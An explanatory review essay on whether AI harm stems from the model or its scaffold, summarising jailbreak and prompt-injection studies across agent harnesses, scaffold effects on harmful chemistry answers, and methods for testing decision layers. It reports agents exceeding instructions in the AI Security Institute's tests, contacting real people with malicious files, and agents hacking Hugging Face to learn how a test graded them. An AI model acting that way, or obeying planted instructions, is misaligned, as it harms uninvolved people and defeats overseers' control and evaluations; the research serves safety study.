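| Plan for the original request, presented as approved | 31.1% | 1.1% | 37.8% | 43.3% |

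The user's request is the same in the first and last rows, so the difference between them is the effect of the scaffold. Gemini was the safest of the four models when asked directly, but its compliance rose from 8.9% to 37.8% in the scaffold. Compliance fell for GPT and Claude. The planner was GPT-4o-mini when Claude was the executor and Claude Haiku otherwise.

Liu and colleagues focus on the first four rows, which add one change at a time. For GPT, rewording the request raised compliance by 21 points, the planner lowered it by 23, and the statement of approval raised it by 2, so comparing only the first and fourth rows would show no difference. For Gemini, all three changes raised compliance, by 30 points in total.

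The researchers, acting as an attacker, reworded the requests themselves. Their results show that these models respond to how a request looks, but not how often a planner would disguise a harmful request on its own. The planner contributed to safety mostly by refusing. GPT complied in 6.3% of cases when the planner refused the original request and in 78.6% when the planner produced steps. Liu and colleagues note that 78.6% is higher than the 64.4% for reworded requests without a planner, and suggest that a planner's steps can make an executor more compliant.

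That inference is weak because the groups are very small (the percentages match 1 of 16 requests and 11 of 14). The planner also chose which requests to pass on, and it probably passed those that looked least harmful, which GPT would have been more likely to accept anyway. A fairer test would send the same 14 requests to GPT directly.

The statement of approval is the easiest part to change. In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues replaced it with an instruction to evaluate the task independently. Compliance fell from 60.0% to 13.3% for GPT and 23.3% for DeepSeek. A developer would need to check that an executor with this instruction still carries out legitimate plans.

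The exact rates depend heavily on which model judges the answers. The study's judge, a language model, produced compliance rates 13 to 28 percentage points higher than two other models did on the same answers. With only 30 requests, none of the separate changes was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, though Gemini's overall rise was. Liu and colleagues then added 84 scenarios adapted from four published benchmarks. In the combined set, rewording raised compliance by 16 points for GPT and Gemini and 24 for DeepSeek, and had almost no effect on Claude. The executors had no tools, so the study measured compliance rather than damage.

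### Scaffolds for scientific work

Lee and colleagues' chemistry experiment also kept the user's request the same, but used scaffolds built for real scientific work. The table gives the full results for undisguised requests, again as the share that received at least one harmful answer out of three.

| Model | Alone | STELLA | CACTUS | ChemToolAgent | Biomni | DrugAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
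| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 2% | 4% | 20% | 24% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 4% | 8% | 8% | 14% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 8% | 14% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4% | 2% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The rate of harmful answers is higher when measured over three attempts than over one, but the increase with the scaffold is large on either measure. In single attempts, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer 50.0% of the time inside DrugAgent and 1.3% of the time without it.

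The newer models changed less, and GPT-6-Luna did not become more harmful in any of the scaffolds. But it refused far less often inside DrugAgent, in 8.7% of attempts instead of 46.0%, so something other than explicit refusal must have kept most of its answers from counting as harmful. They may have been incomplete or technically wrong. Lee and colleagues warn that such failures are unlikely to protect anyone for long as models improve.

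Lee and colleagues also tested the models with an automated attacker that revised its requests after reading the model's replies. It succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 alone, but on 38% to 60% when the model was inside a scaffold. For GPT-6-Luna, the rate rose from 2% to between 8% and 30%. For GPT-5.2, the rate was 56% without a scaffold, and one scaffold, CACTUS, reduced it to 36%. The researchers ran each attack only once because of the cost, so they could not measure how much the rates vary between runs.

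The scientific tools do not seem to explain why the attack succeeded more often with the scaffolds than against the model alone. When Lee and colleagues disabled STELLA's external tools, the attack's success rate against GPT-5.5 fell from 54% to 52%, a difference of one request. Disabling STELLA's memory raised the rate to 56%, and disabling Biomni's tools raised it from 56% to 60%. The increase therefore didn't require these tools or STELLA's memory. It may have come from the scaffolds' instructions or from how they organise repeated calls. Removing a part can also disrupt the rest of a scaffold, and the researchers do not claim to have found the cause.

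Better scientific performance did not explain the increase in harmful answers either. On a set of difficult science questions, ChemToolAgent raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 62% to 68%, while DrugAgent lowered it to 28%, yet both made the model more likely to give harmful answers. STELLA raised accuracy to 76% without increasing harmful answers to direct requests. GPT-5.5 made all the harmfulness judgments, so some answers that counted as harmful may have contained chemistry that would not work.

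### The same attack in different scaffolds

In the chemistry study, the user asked for harm. *HarnessRisk* tests agents when the user's request is legitimate but the material the agent works with contains a hostile instruction. The instruction might be in a message, a web page, a set-up guide or an extension to the agent. Each of the 128 cases starts in a fresh simulated environment and includes three messages from the user. The researchers ran every case three times and recorded whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded.

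Attack success rates ranged from 12.6% to 80.9% across 14 combinations of model and scaffold. Four models ran in all three scaffolds, including OpenClaw, the agent Yue had used.

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 was more than four times as vulnerable in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. It was the safest of the four models in Nanobot, while MiniMax M3 was the safest in the other two scaffolds. The choice of model still mattered more on average. Average vulnerability ranged from 24% to 67% across the models and from 33% to 55% across the scaffolds.

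A scaffold can look safer because its agent gets less done. This may partly explain the difference between scaffolds for DeepSeek, which completed 94.5% of its users' tasks in OpenClaw but 80.0% in Nanobot. It explains little of the difference for GLM-5.2, which completed 95.3% and 92.9% respectively. In one case, GLM-5.2 released newly changed passwords or keys in OpenClaw but rejected the same hostile request in Nanobot. The researchers suggest that the scaffolds present a message's source and the user's authorisation differently, but they could not confirm this because they compared complete scaffolds.

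In all three scaffolds, attacks succeeded most often when the user was setting up the agent. Many of these attacks changed a security setting during a job the user had authorised. The model had to recognise that one value in a legitimate set-up was dangerous, which is harder than spotting a request unrelated to the task.

Recognising the danger often didn't prevent the attack. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 explicitly identified a security risk in 92.2% of runs and the attack succeeded in 54.7%, so both happened in at least 46.9% of runs. In Hermes, the same model identified a risk less often (61.9% of runs), but the attack also succeeded less often (23.8%), so choosing the scaffold with more warnings would have meant choosing the more dangerous one.

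## Is the harm the layer's or the model's?

When an agent deletes the wrong files, its model may have guessed badly, its scaffold may have dropped an instruction, or its wrapper may run anything it receives. People who think safety depends mainly on the decision layer can defend that view with four premises:

1. A model's output does harm only through what people or software do with it.
2. The same model does different amounts of harm in different decision layers.
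3. The difference is therefore due to the layer.
4. Testing the model alone therefore cannot show that a system is safe.

The last premise matters most in practice because it affects what developers and regulators should test. It also needs less support than it appears to in the list. If a model does more harm in one layer than in another, no single safety score for the model can be right for both systems, even if people disagree about whether the model or the layer is to blame.

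### Outputs that do harm by themselves

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the best-known case for the first premise in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how someone will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which attackers send emails that trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click, and a marketer might want a very similar one. The malicious part is on a web page that isn't shown to the model, so the model could refuse to help phishers only by refusing marketers too.

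They make the same point about disinformation. Even a model that never wrote anything false could summarise real news stories for someone who then added a misleading context. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they explain that a phishing attack consists of steps that are harmless on their own. The harm comes from how the attacker combines them, and this information "exists only in the attacker's orchestration code". That code is a decision layer that the attacker built.

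Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse, but they name some content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They originally put nonconsensual intimate images in the same category, but a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person consented. They still think it is reasonable for a model to refuse all requests for nudes. They apply the same reasoning that sets a threshold, since refusing these requests burdens legitimate users much less than refusing all requests for emails would.

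Other text, such as a wrong drug dose or polling date, does harm as soon as someone believes it. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude reliance on bad medical and legal advice from their argument and agree that studying the model makes sense there. A defender of the first premise could correctly reply that displaying the text is also an action, which a filter could have prevented. But if the software displays every answer unchanged, the layer does not explain why some answers are harmful and others aren't. A score can also determine the outcome when banks follow it almost automatically, as German banks did with SCHUFA's, or when it misjudges a whole group's risk, as the audit of a US lending platform found.

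### Similar success, different harm

The chemistry and *HarnessRisk* experiments provide good support for the second premise, because some models became far more dangerous in one scaffold than in another. Two studies of coding agents seem to provide evidence against it.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Vats and Golev ran two models in three scaffolds on the same 50 command-line tasks. They measured how many tasks each combination solved and how many tokens it used, which largely determines the cost.

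| Scaffold | Solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1.15 million | 1.55 million |

OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, though some of that gap may come from how each scaffold counts tokens. The largest difference in success rate between scaffolds was eight percentage points, which could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 18 points. The paper's table of failures implies slightly different success rates, with a largest gap of ten points. The study is also too small to show that the choice of model matters more, because the two models differed by only four to ten points in the same scaffold.

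Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models. They also repeated runs without changing anything, a control most comparisons lack, to measure how much results vary by chance. On 45 difficult programming tasks, a typical repeat flipped 13% of tasks between success and failure. Switching scaffolds also flipped 13%, while switching models flipped 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they made 12 comparisons between two scaffolds with the same model, and in eight they ruled out a difference of more than five points.

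There were exceptions. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored eight to nine points lower on the 445 tasks than the other two scaffolds. A likely reason is that it did not ask the model to continue when a response reached the length limit. This happened in 34 attempts, and 33 of them failed. But with a DeepSeek model on the difficult tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one of the other scaffolds. A developer who tested the scaffolds with only one of these models could therefore choose the wrong scaffold for the other.

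Neither study measured harm. The agents worked in isolated environments, and the tests checked whether they had completed the task, not whether they had taken unacceptable risks. *HarnessRisk* measured both task success and risk, and found that GLM-5.2 was about equally successful in two scaffolds but far more vulnerable to attack in one of them. Success rates also don't distinguish between kinds of failure. According to Vats and Golev, OpenHands-SDK ended with a plausible but wrong solution in 14 of 100 attempts, while the other two scaffolds never did and, when they failed, usually stopped or ran out of time. A wrong solution is more dangerous than an unfinished one for a user who trusts the agent's work.

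Other evidence suggests that scaffolds also matter a great deal for task success. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) analysed a public leaderboard of 18 models that ran in several scaffolds. They predicted each score from its cost and the benchmark, then found that knowing the scaffold improved the prediction more than knowing the model did. In the strongest cases, moving from a general scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

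These results conflict less than they appear to. Gundlach and colleagues give a scaffold credit for reaching the same score at lower cost, and the coding studies also found large differences in cost. The leaderboard mostly compares one general scaffold with others built for particular benchmarks, whereas Liu and Han compared three mature products for the same job. The share of variation a study attributes to scaffolds or models depends on how much the scaffolds and models it tests differ. In an earlier study that Liu and Han cite, one scaffold solved 19.1% of tasks with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Good scaffolds may have similar success rates, but a bad connection can prevent a model from completing most of the tasks it could otherwise solve.

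### When each cause accounts for the whole difference

The third premise is that a difference between layers is due to the layer. In an invented example, a company tests two models and two layers on the same clean-up jobs. The careful model asks the user whenever it isn't sure what to delete, and the hasty model guesses. One layer asks for confirmation before every deletion and the other doesn't. The table shows how often each combination of model and layer deletes something the user wanted to keep.

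| | Layer with confirmation | Layer without confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Careful model | 2% | 2% |
| Hasty model | 2% | 20% |

An engineer keeps the hasty model, removes the confirmation step, and sees harm rise from 2% to 20%. The engineer attributes all 18 extra percentage points to the layer. A colleague keeps the layer without confirmation, replaces the careful model with the hasty one, and attributes the same rise to the model. Both measurements are correct, but adding the two attributions counts the same 18 points twice, for a total of 36.

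This happens because the causes interact, which means that the effect of one depends on the other. To measure the interaction, subtract the effect of the layer on the careful model from its effect on the hasty one:

interaction = (20 − 2) − (2 − 2) = 18 points

If the causes worked separately, the result would be zero. For example, a missing confirmation step might add 6 percentage points with either model, and the hasty model might add 12 in either layer. The four rates would then be 2%, 8%, 14% and 20%, and the company could correctly attribute a third of the increase to the layer and two-thirds to the model.

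With the rates in the table, the company could still divide the 18 points between the layer and the model by averaging over the two orders in which it could change them. Changing only one has no effect, so whichever it changes second gets all 18 points. Each part's average is nine, which is known in game theory as its Shapley value. The shares add up to 18, but they could mislead someone deciding what to repair, since fixing either part would remove all 18 points rather than nine.

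The chemistry experiment came close to this pattern, since the scaffold DrugAgent made GPT-5.2 far more harmful but not GPT-6-Luna. The problem can also recur inside the layer, because the parts of a scaffold depend on one another (Rombaut, 2026, *Inside the Scaffold*). For example, a confirmation step is more useful if the wrapper shows the user the folder's full location.

A fixed-model comparison can therefore show that a particular change of layer made a difference with a particular model, but it cannot divide the blame between the layer and the model. That requires a standard for what each was supposed to do. If the product promised to confirm every deletion, the layer without confirmation is defective. If the model received the user's instruction to ask, it is at fault as well. Another approach, which Narayanan and Kapoor mention in connection with companies that host models, assigns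 responsibility to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. In the example, that may be the company that builds the agent, since adding a confirmation step is easier than retraining a model.

Real incidents can involve faults in both the layer and the model. In 2026, Scientific American reported on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions on the internet, such as contacting real people with malicious files. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to measure the agents' full abilities. It had also misconfigured some prompts and had no monitoring designed to watch the tests live. All of these belong to the layer. But in some runs the agents went beyond their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended, and the layer's setup is no excuse for that. With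 filters or better monitoring, the same behaviour might have done no harm.

### What a test of the model can show

Safety engineers have long had to decide whether to test a part or the whole system. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "upstream" safety, which concerns what a general AI model can do, from "downstream" safety, which concerns a system in use. In the paper's example, a humanoid robot in a care home might have to limit its force when it touches frail people who move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before maintenance workers approach. Testing the robot by itself would not show which safeguard it needs.

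Engineers sometimes assess a part before they know where it will go. McDermid and colleagues describe an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to each wheel or to an axle. They found it harder to analyse every possible arrangement than one actual car. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

They also compare the failure rates accepted for AI models and for other safety-critical systems. In reported tests of AI models, tens of percent of attempts to bypass safeguards succeed, while other safety-critical systems may aim for less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Whether the AI figure is acceptable depends on the rest of the system. If someone made one attempt an hour and 10% succeeded, the other safeguards would have to stop all but one in 100,000 of the successful attempts to meet the stricter target.

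Testing the model alone could be enough if it showed that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting. Developers call this an inability argument. But realistic settings include every layer in which someone might plausibly put the model, so the test would have to try the more dangerous layers. In the chemistry experiment, testing GPT-5.2 by itself would have missed most of the harmful answers it gave inside DrugAgent.

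Even so, there are good reasons to work on the model. O'Keefe argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. If 1,000 companies use a model in their products, a single improvement to it can help all of them, including those that would never repair their own layers. A new fault can spread just as widely. It can also cause what safety engineers call a common-mode failure, by defeating a safeguard that relies on the same model to check its own work.

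A good enough model might also compensate for a bad layer. It could notice that a tool deletes files permanently and ask the user before using it, even if no rule requires that. This is a serious objection to treating safety as a matter for the layer alone, and it will become stronger as models improve.

However, a better model can help only so much, because no model can act on an instruction that the layer has removed. Suppose 100 people ask an agent to clear their inboxes, and five of them tell it to ask before deleting anything. The scaffold's summary then drops that condition, as may have happened in Summer Yue's case. The model receives the same input for all 100 people, so it can't treat the five differently. It can either delete without asking, against the wishes of those five, or always ask and bother the 95 who didn't want to be asked. By the threshold formula, it should ask if an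 unwanted deletion is more than 19 times as bad as a needless question. A good model would probably ask, but all 100 people can get what they wanted only if the scaffold keeps the instruction.

The phishing example has the same structure, since the marketer and the attacker send the model the same request. One response is to give the model more information about its users, but *AI as Normal Technology* warns that this would require extensive access to personal data, which creates new risks of leaks. The inbox case is easier because the user had already supplied the missing instruction and the scaffold only had to pass it on. A better model also helps little when the fault occurs after its output, as when a wrapper drops the quotation marks from a correct command and deletes the wrong folders.

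The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions and call aligning and testing models useful, while O'Keefe accepts that some measures belong outside the model. They disagree mainly about how often the model is the right place to act. McDermid and colleagues treat upstream safety as a field of its own that should also give downstream engineers information, such as how a model tends to fail.

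The disagreement has become more pressing since agents began causing incidents that no user intended. In one, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how the test graded them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) observe that the AI safety community has largely treated such incidents as a crisis for alignment. They describe their position as a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity. In their 2025 essay, they had already extended their argument from misuse to misalignment and written that the main defences against both lie downstream of the model.

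In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails on How We Use It*, Dhar and Sedoc (2026) consider it practically impossible to get firm guarantees from the technology itself, and call for legislation and company monitoring to limit its use. Their conclusion fits the evidence that the same model can be much safer in one layer than in another. But developers may still be able to improve a model's behaviour without being able to guarantee it, and limits on use depend on someone enforcing them.

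Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues the other side in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* (2026). He welcomes outside controls as an extra defence, but he considers a model fundamentally misaligned if it gets around its instructions and restrictions to complete a task when the user plainly doesn't want that. A control that stops such a model in one product leaves the same tendency in every other product that uses the model. In the invented table, a company that adds a confirmation step makes one system safe, but the model is still hasty.

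### Whether to call it misalignment

Whether these harms count as misalignment depends on the definition, and none is settled. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on what makes a topic part of AI safety. *AI as Normal Technology* defines misaligned AI as AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user. It treats accidents, in which the system fails to work as designed, as a separate category. By this definition, the bank that forgets to update its cut-off has a misaligned system, while a wrapper that drops quotation marks has caused an accident. Under the broader meaning, which covers any cause, both systems are misaligned.

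Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, distinguish alignment, which they describe as driven by context and preferences, from capability control, which sets firm limits on what a model may do, even when someone is trying to get around them. They count guardrails on a deployed system's inputs, outputs and actions as capability control. In their terms, a permission check that lets a forbidden command through would be a failure of control, whether or not the model was aligned.

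The broad meaning of misalignment is useful because a company that looks for problems only in its models could check a credit score or a language model thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and still run a system that works against the company's intentions. It also allows a stale cut-off and a lost instruction to be discussed as versions of one problem.

Using "misaligned" for both the model and the system can hide which part needs repair. If a news report blames a file path error on "misaligned AI", readers may think the model meant to destroy the files. A company can make the opposite mistake if an agent ignores a clear instruction and the company calls this a configuration problem, then uses the same model elsewhere without retraining it. It is clearer to say whether the model or the system is misaligned and, in an incident report, to name the fault itself, such as "deleted the files without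 the required approval".

The broad meaning also leaves out harms that the people in charge intend. A phisher's agent does what the phisher wants. A lender's rule that refuses every non-citizen without a green card may be unfair or illegal, but if the lender intended it, the system that applies it is not misaligned with the lender.

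## Testing the decision layer separately

It is better to find a fault before it causes an incident, such as the loss of a database. Engineers can test a decision layer without a model, with a fixed model, on old records, or on live cases. The tests that take fewer resources usually reveal less about how much harm the finished system will do.

### Scripted outputs

The simplest test replaces the model with a script that always gives the right output. If the system still does harm, the fault is in the decision layer. An engineer could script the correct command to delete the folder "old builds" and check whether anything else disappears. A lender could supply the layer with a correct risk estimate for every applicant and see who is still refused. Some people would still be refused under Earnest's alleged immigration rule.

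To test a threshold, the script that stands in for the model should output correct probabilities rather than correct predictions of the outcome. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 12% risk of default, and 12 of them later default. A script given the actual outcomes would score those 12 at 100% and the other 88 at 0%. Cut-offs of 10% and 15% would then lead to the same, correct decisions, so the test would miss that a 10% cut-off rejects all 100 applicants when 12% is the best estimate anyone can make.

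Engineers also can't test safeguards meant to catch mistakes by using only perfect outputs, because an agent whose commands are all correct is equally safe with or without a confirmation step. They therefore script bad outputs too, such as a command to delete the root of a drive, and check that the layer blocks them. These tests cover only the mistakes their designers thought of, and don't measure how often a real model makes them. A script can check whether a summary still contains the user's instruction, but not whether a model would follow it.

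### Comparisons with a real model

A fixed-model comparison measures whether changing the layer alters the harm a particular model does. Language models can respond differently to the same request, so a single run in each layer is not enough. Liu and Han raise this problem with the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, where one model's scores in five harnesses spanned 4.9 points. Most of those comparisons used single runs, so the harnesses may not explain the whole spread. In Liu and Han's own tests, repeats flipped 13% of results. At that rate, scores from five runs of one unchanged system on a 100-task benchmark would typically span about six points. A developer therefore needs to repeat the runs with the old layer as well as the new one.

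Both layers also need the same scoring. Gringras read raw answers alongside their scores and found a software bug that had created a false 48-point gap on a test of factual recall. Where a language model judged the answers, Gringras first removed traces of the scaffold so that the judge could not easily identify the set-up that produced them.

A factorial design runs every model in every layer, which reveals whether a change of layer affects all the models alike. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, crossed four harnesses with four models and calculated how far each pairing departed from what the averages predicted:

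residual = rate for the pairing − model's average − layer's average + overall average

They used this calculation for the share of runs that ended normally with a result they could score, but it works equally well for harm. In the invented clean-up example, the hasty model wrongly deletes something in 20% of jobs when there is no confirmation step. The hasty model's average across both layers is 11%, as is the average across both models without a confirmation step. The overall average is 6.5%, so the residual is 20 − 11 − 11 + 6.5 = 4.5 points.

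A residual also depends on what else is in the comparison, so a developer should not treat it as a fixed property of one pairing. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses and reported a residual of +4.62 points for GLM-5.3-Flash in Goose. That residual fell to +1.92 when the researchers left out a different model, Qwen3.8.

Full grids require many runs and often have gaps. Gringras needed 62,808 answers to test six models in four set-ups on 2,617 cases. *HarnessSafe* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that persist in an agent's memory, tools and other stored material, includes harnesses that could not run all 328 cases, so their scores are not directly comparable with the rest. Testing every model in the same harness makes the conditions more equal, but customers may use a different one. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) addresses this by testing seven models in OpenClaw,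 along with three pairings of a model with its vendor's own harness.

When a whole harness changes, engineers can't tell which part caused a difference in results. *ShellBench* (2026) tested twelve models in up to five harnesses, but each change of harness altered the prompt, the tools and the runtime together. Engineers can narrow down the cause with an ablation, which removes one component at a time. *Beyond the Model* (2026) applies this approach to coding agents and measures the components' separate and combined effects.

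The combined effect of safeguards matters because one can make up for the loss of another. Suppose an agent's decision layer requires confirmation before deleting files and keeps deleted files for 48 hours. Users permanently lose something they wanted in 1% of jobs with both safeguards, 2% with either one alone and 20% with neither. Removing one safeguard at a time suggests that each prevents losses in only 1% of jobs, but together they prevent losses in 19%. An engineer can detect this by also starting with no safeguards and adding one at a time. Testing every combination of six components would take 2⁶ = 64 versions of the layer, so most developers will have to choose the combinations most likely to matter.

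Removing an instruction also shortens the prompt, and the model may react to the change in length. A third version, with neutral text of the same length in place of the instruction, helps separate the two effects. The engineer should also check that the edit worked. If a search-and-replace command finds no match, the test compares the layer with itself and will probably find no difference.

### Replaying old records

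A lender can run last year's scores through a new cut-off to see which decisions would change, but this won't show whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Inverse-propensity estimation can fill this gap if the old rule took each relevant action at random with a known probability. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* gives the formula. Let μ(a|x) be the probability that the old rule takes action a in case x, and π(a|x) the probability that the new rule does. If r_i is the recorded result of case i, and there are n cases, then

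estimated value of the new rule = (1/n) × Σ [π(a_i|x_i) / μ(a_i|x_i)] × r_i

A case gets more weight if the action taken in that case was rare under the old rule but would be common under the new one, because the case also represents similar cases that the old rule treated differently.

Suppose 1,000 loan applicants each have a 12% risk of default, and the old rule approved each with 20% probability. It approved 200, of whom 176 repaid and earned the bank 150 each, while 24 defaulted and cost it 900 each. The total profit was 4,800. The new rule would approve everyone, so each applicant the old rule approved gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and each it refused gets zero. The new rule's estimated profit is 5 × 4,800/1,000 = 24 per applicant. The estimate's standard error is also about 24, so the bank would need many more applicants to be confident that these loans are profitable.

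The method fails if the old rule never took the action the new rule chooses. If the bank had refused all 1,000 applicants, every weight and the estimate itself would be zero, although the true value is 24. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) explains that the size of this error equals the expected result of the actions missing from the records. The error can also hide harm. If a repaid loan earned only 100, the true value would be −20, but the estimate would still be zero. If an agent's permission check has always blocked deletions, its records contain no harm from deletions, so removing the check appears harmless. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) proves that using such estimates to choose a new rule can lead to a bad choice even with unlimited data.

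Every fixed threshold has this problem, since cases above the cut-off always receive one action and cases below it always receive another. According to *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022), the useful cases under a fixed rule are those near the boundary, where similar cases received different actions. To learn about applicants further below the cut-off, a bank would have to approve a few at random and record the probability of approval.

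Replay also fails when actions change later inputs. Suppose a bank with a cut-off of 650 refuses an applicant whose credit score is 640, and she applies again a year later with the same score. With a cut-off of 630, she would have received the first loan and might have raised her score to 715 by repaying it. A replay with the cut-off at 630 would still use 640 for her second application.

*Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2020) treats a new rule as an intervention in a causal model, replacing the equation for the decision and recalculating everything that depends on it. In one example, people above a threshold receive a treatment that raises their scores, while people below it go untreated and their scores fall. A group that starts with higher scores can then increase its lead over time, which a replay with fixed scores would miss. If researchers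 know how actions affect later inputs, they can simulate the new rule. Otherwise, they have to estimate its effects from old data and causal assumptions that may be wrong.

Agents make this problem worse because each step depends on the previous ones. Replaying a session through a stricter permission check might show that the check would have blocked the agent's seventh command. The rest of the recording doesn't show what would have happened next, because the model would have received a refusal and might have tried a more dangerous route. To find out, an engineer has to continue the session with the real model in an isolated copy of its environment. Inverse-propensity weights don't help much with long sessions because they multiply at every step. Six steps with a weight of 5 each would give a session a weight of 15,625, so one unusual session could dominate the estimate.

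### Live cases

Van Calster and colleagues stress that good ranking and calibration are not enough to establish that a model should guide treatment. Even a decision curve doesn't show how staff will respond to an alert. A hospital can start with a silent run, where the new decision layer receives live data and records what it would have done without alerting anyone. The hospital then learns how many alerts to expect, how early they would come and whether missing data causes errors.

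A silent run cannot show whether alerts would help patients, and current care can distort its results. If a doctor notices an infection and treats it early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the silent alert will then count as a false alarm. For agents, a silent run mainly tests the first proposed action, since later actions depend on what happens when the software carries out the first.

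Once the decision layer is in use, a hospital can isolate the combined effect of an alert and the response to it by comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold, as the Stanford study of deterioration alerts did. The result applies only near the threshold, and the comparison assumes that nothing else changes at that score and that staff cannot adjust selected scores to cross it. If a lender's underwriters can adjust an application until it passes, applicants just above the cut-off may differ from those just below it in ways the score doesn't capture. A cluster of scores just above the cut-off is a warning sign of such adjustments.

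Randomising the layer requires fewer assumptions, because chance decides which cases get the new version. The kidney-injury trial did this to separate the effect of showing an alert from the finding behind it. Effects can still spread between groups, for example if doctors who see alerts for some patients start watching all their patients more closely. Randomising whole wards can reduce this, but usually requires more patients.

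Comparing rates of rare harms requires very large trials. If one layer causes a harmful deletion in 1 of 1,000 sessions and another in 2 of 1,000, a developer needs about 23,500 sessions per layer for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Users in the worse group may lose files during the trial. Randomised trials are therefore more suitable when people can undo the action, or when there is no strong reason to expect one version to be worse.

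### Showing that harm is small

Developers often want to show that a new layer is no more dangerous than the old one, but a test that finds no significant difference may have too little data to detect one. Suppose the estimated change in the rate of harm is +1 percentage point, with a confidence interval from −5 to +7. The new layer could be much safer or much more dangerous.

Equivalence testing starts with a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Researchers set it before they see the results, so that they cannot widen it afterward to make the layer pass. They then run two tests, one to rule out an increase larger than the margin and one to rule out a decrease larger than the margin. With the usual 5% error rate, the layer passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

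ReAct's 0.8-point drop in safe answers was statistically significant (p = 0.017 after correction for multiple tests) and probably real, but small enough to count as equivalent under Gringras's two-point margin. If about 80% of answers are safe with both layers, a test with this margin needs roughly 6,900 independent answers from each layer to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence. Using the same questions for both layers can reduce that number.

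The equivalence margin has to be small enough for the harm being tested. With a margin of two percentage points, databases destroyed in 0.1% of sessions and in 1.5% of sessions could count as equivalent results, even though the second rate is 15 times the first. A developer also has to run the test on the model it will use.

If a test finds no harmful acts at all, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate. With a true rate of p, the chance of no harmful acts in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

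(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 runs without a harmful act, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful acts is about 0.1%. At that bound, an agent that handles 10,000 jobs a day could still commit up to ten harmful acts daily. A single harmful act in the 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%. To support a limit of one in a million, a developer would need about three million runs without a harmful act.

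The calculation is valid only if the runs are independent and resemble real use, and the test detects every harmful act. If a developer runs 30 tasks 100 times each, and the agent behaves the same way every time it sees a given task, the developer effectively has only 30 runs and the bound is about 10%. If the test detects only half of harmful acts, the bound doubles. An attacker who searches for weaknesses can also cause failures far more often than ordinary users.

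### Whether "separately" makes sense

Several researchers argue that only complete configurations can be tested for safety. *HarnessRisk* bases this conclusion on the large differences it found when the same models ran in different harnesses, and Gringras considers testing each scaffold configuration the minimum requirement. The main reason is that the same layer can make one model safer and another more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem across tasks, where a pairing could do better than its predicted average on one benchmark and worse on another.

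*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, found that the choice of harness affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones, which often did harm in all the harnesses. A developer who tests a layer with a cheap, weak model could therefore conclude that the layer hardly matters, then release it with a stronger model whose safety depends on it more.

These tests are worth running even when average effects are small, because averages can hide opposite effects, as they did for sycophancy. In Gringras's data, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Gringras also estimated how reliably one combined safety score would compare models across the different tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, which is too uncertain to justify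 using such a score to decide whether to release a model.

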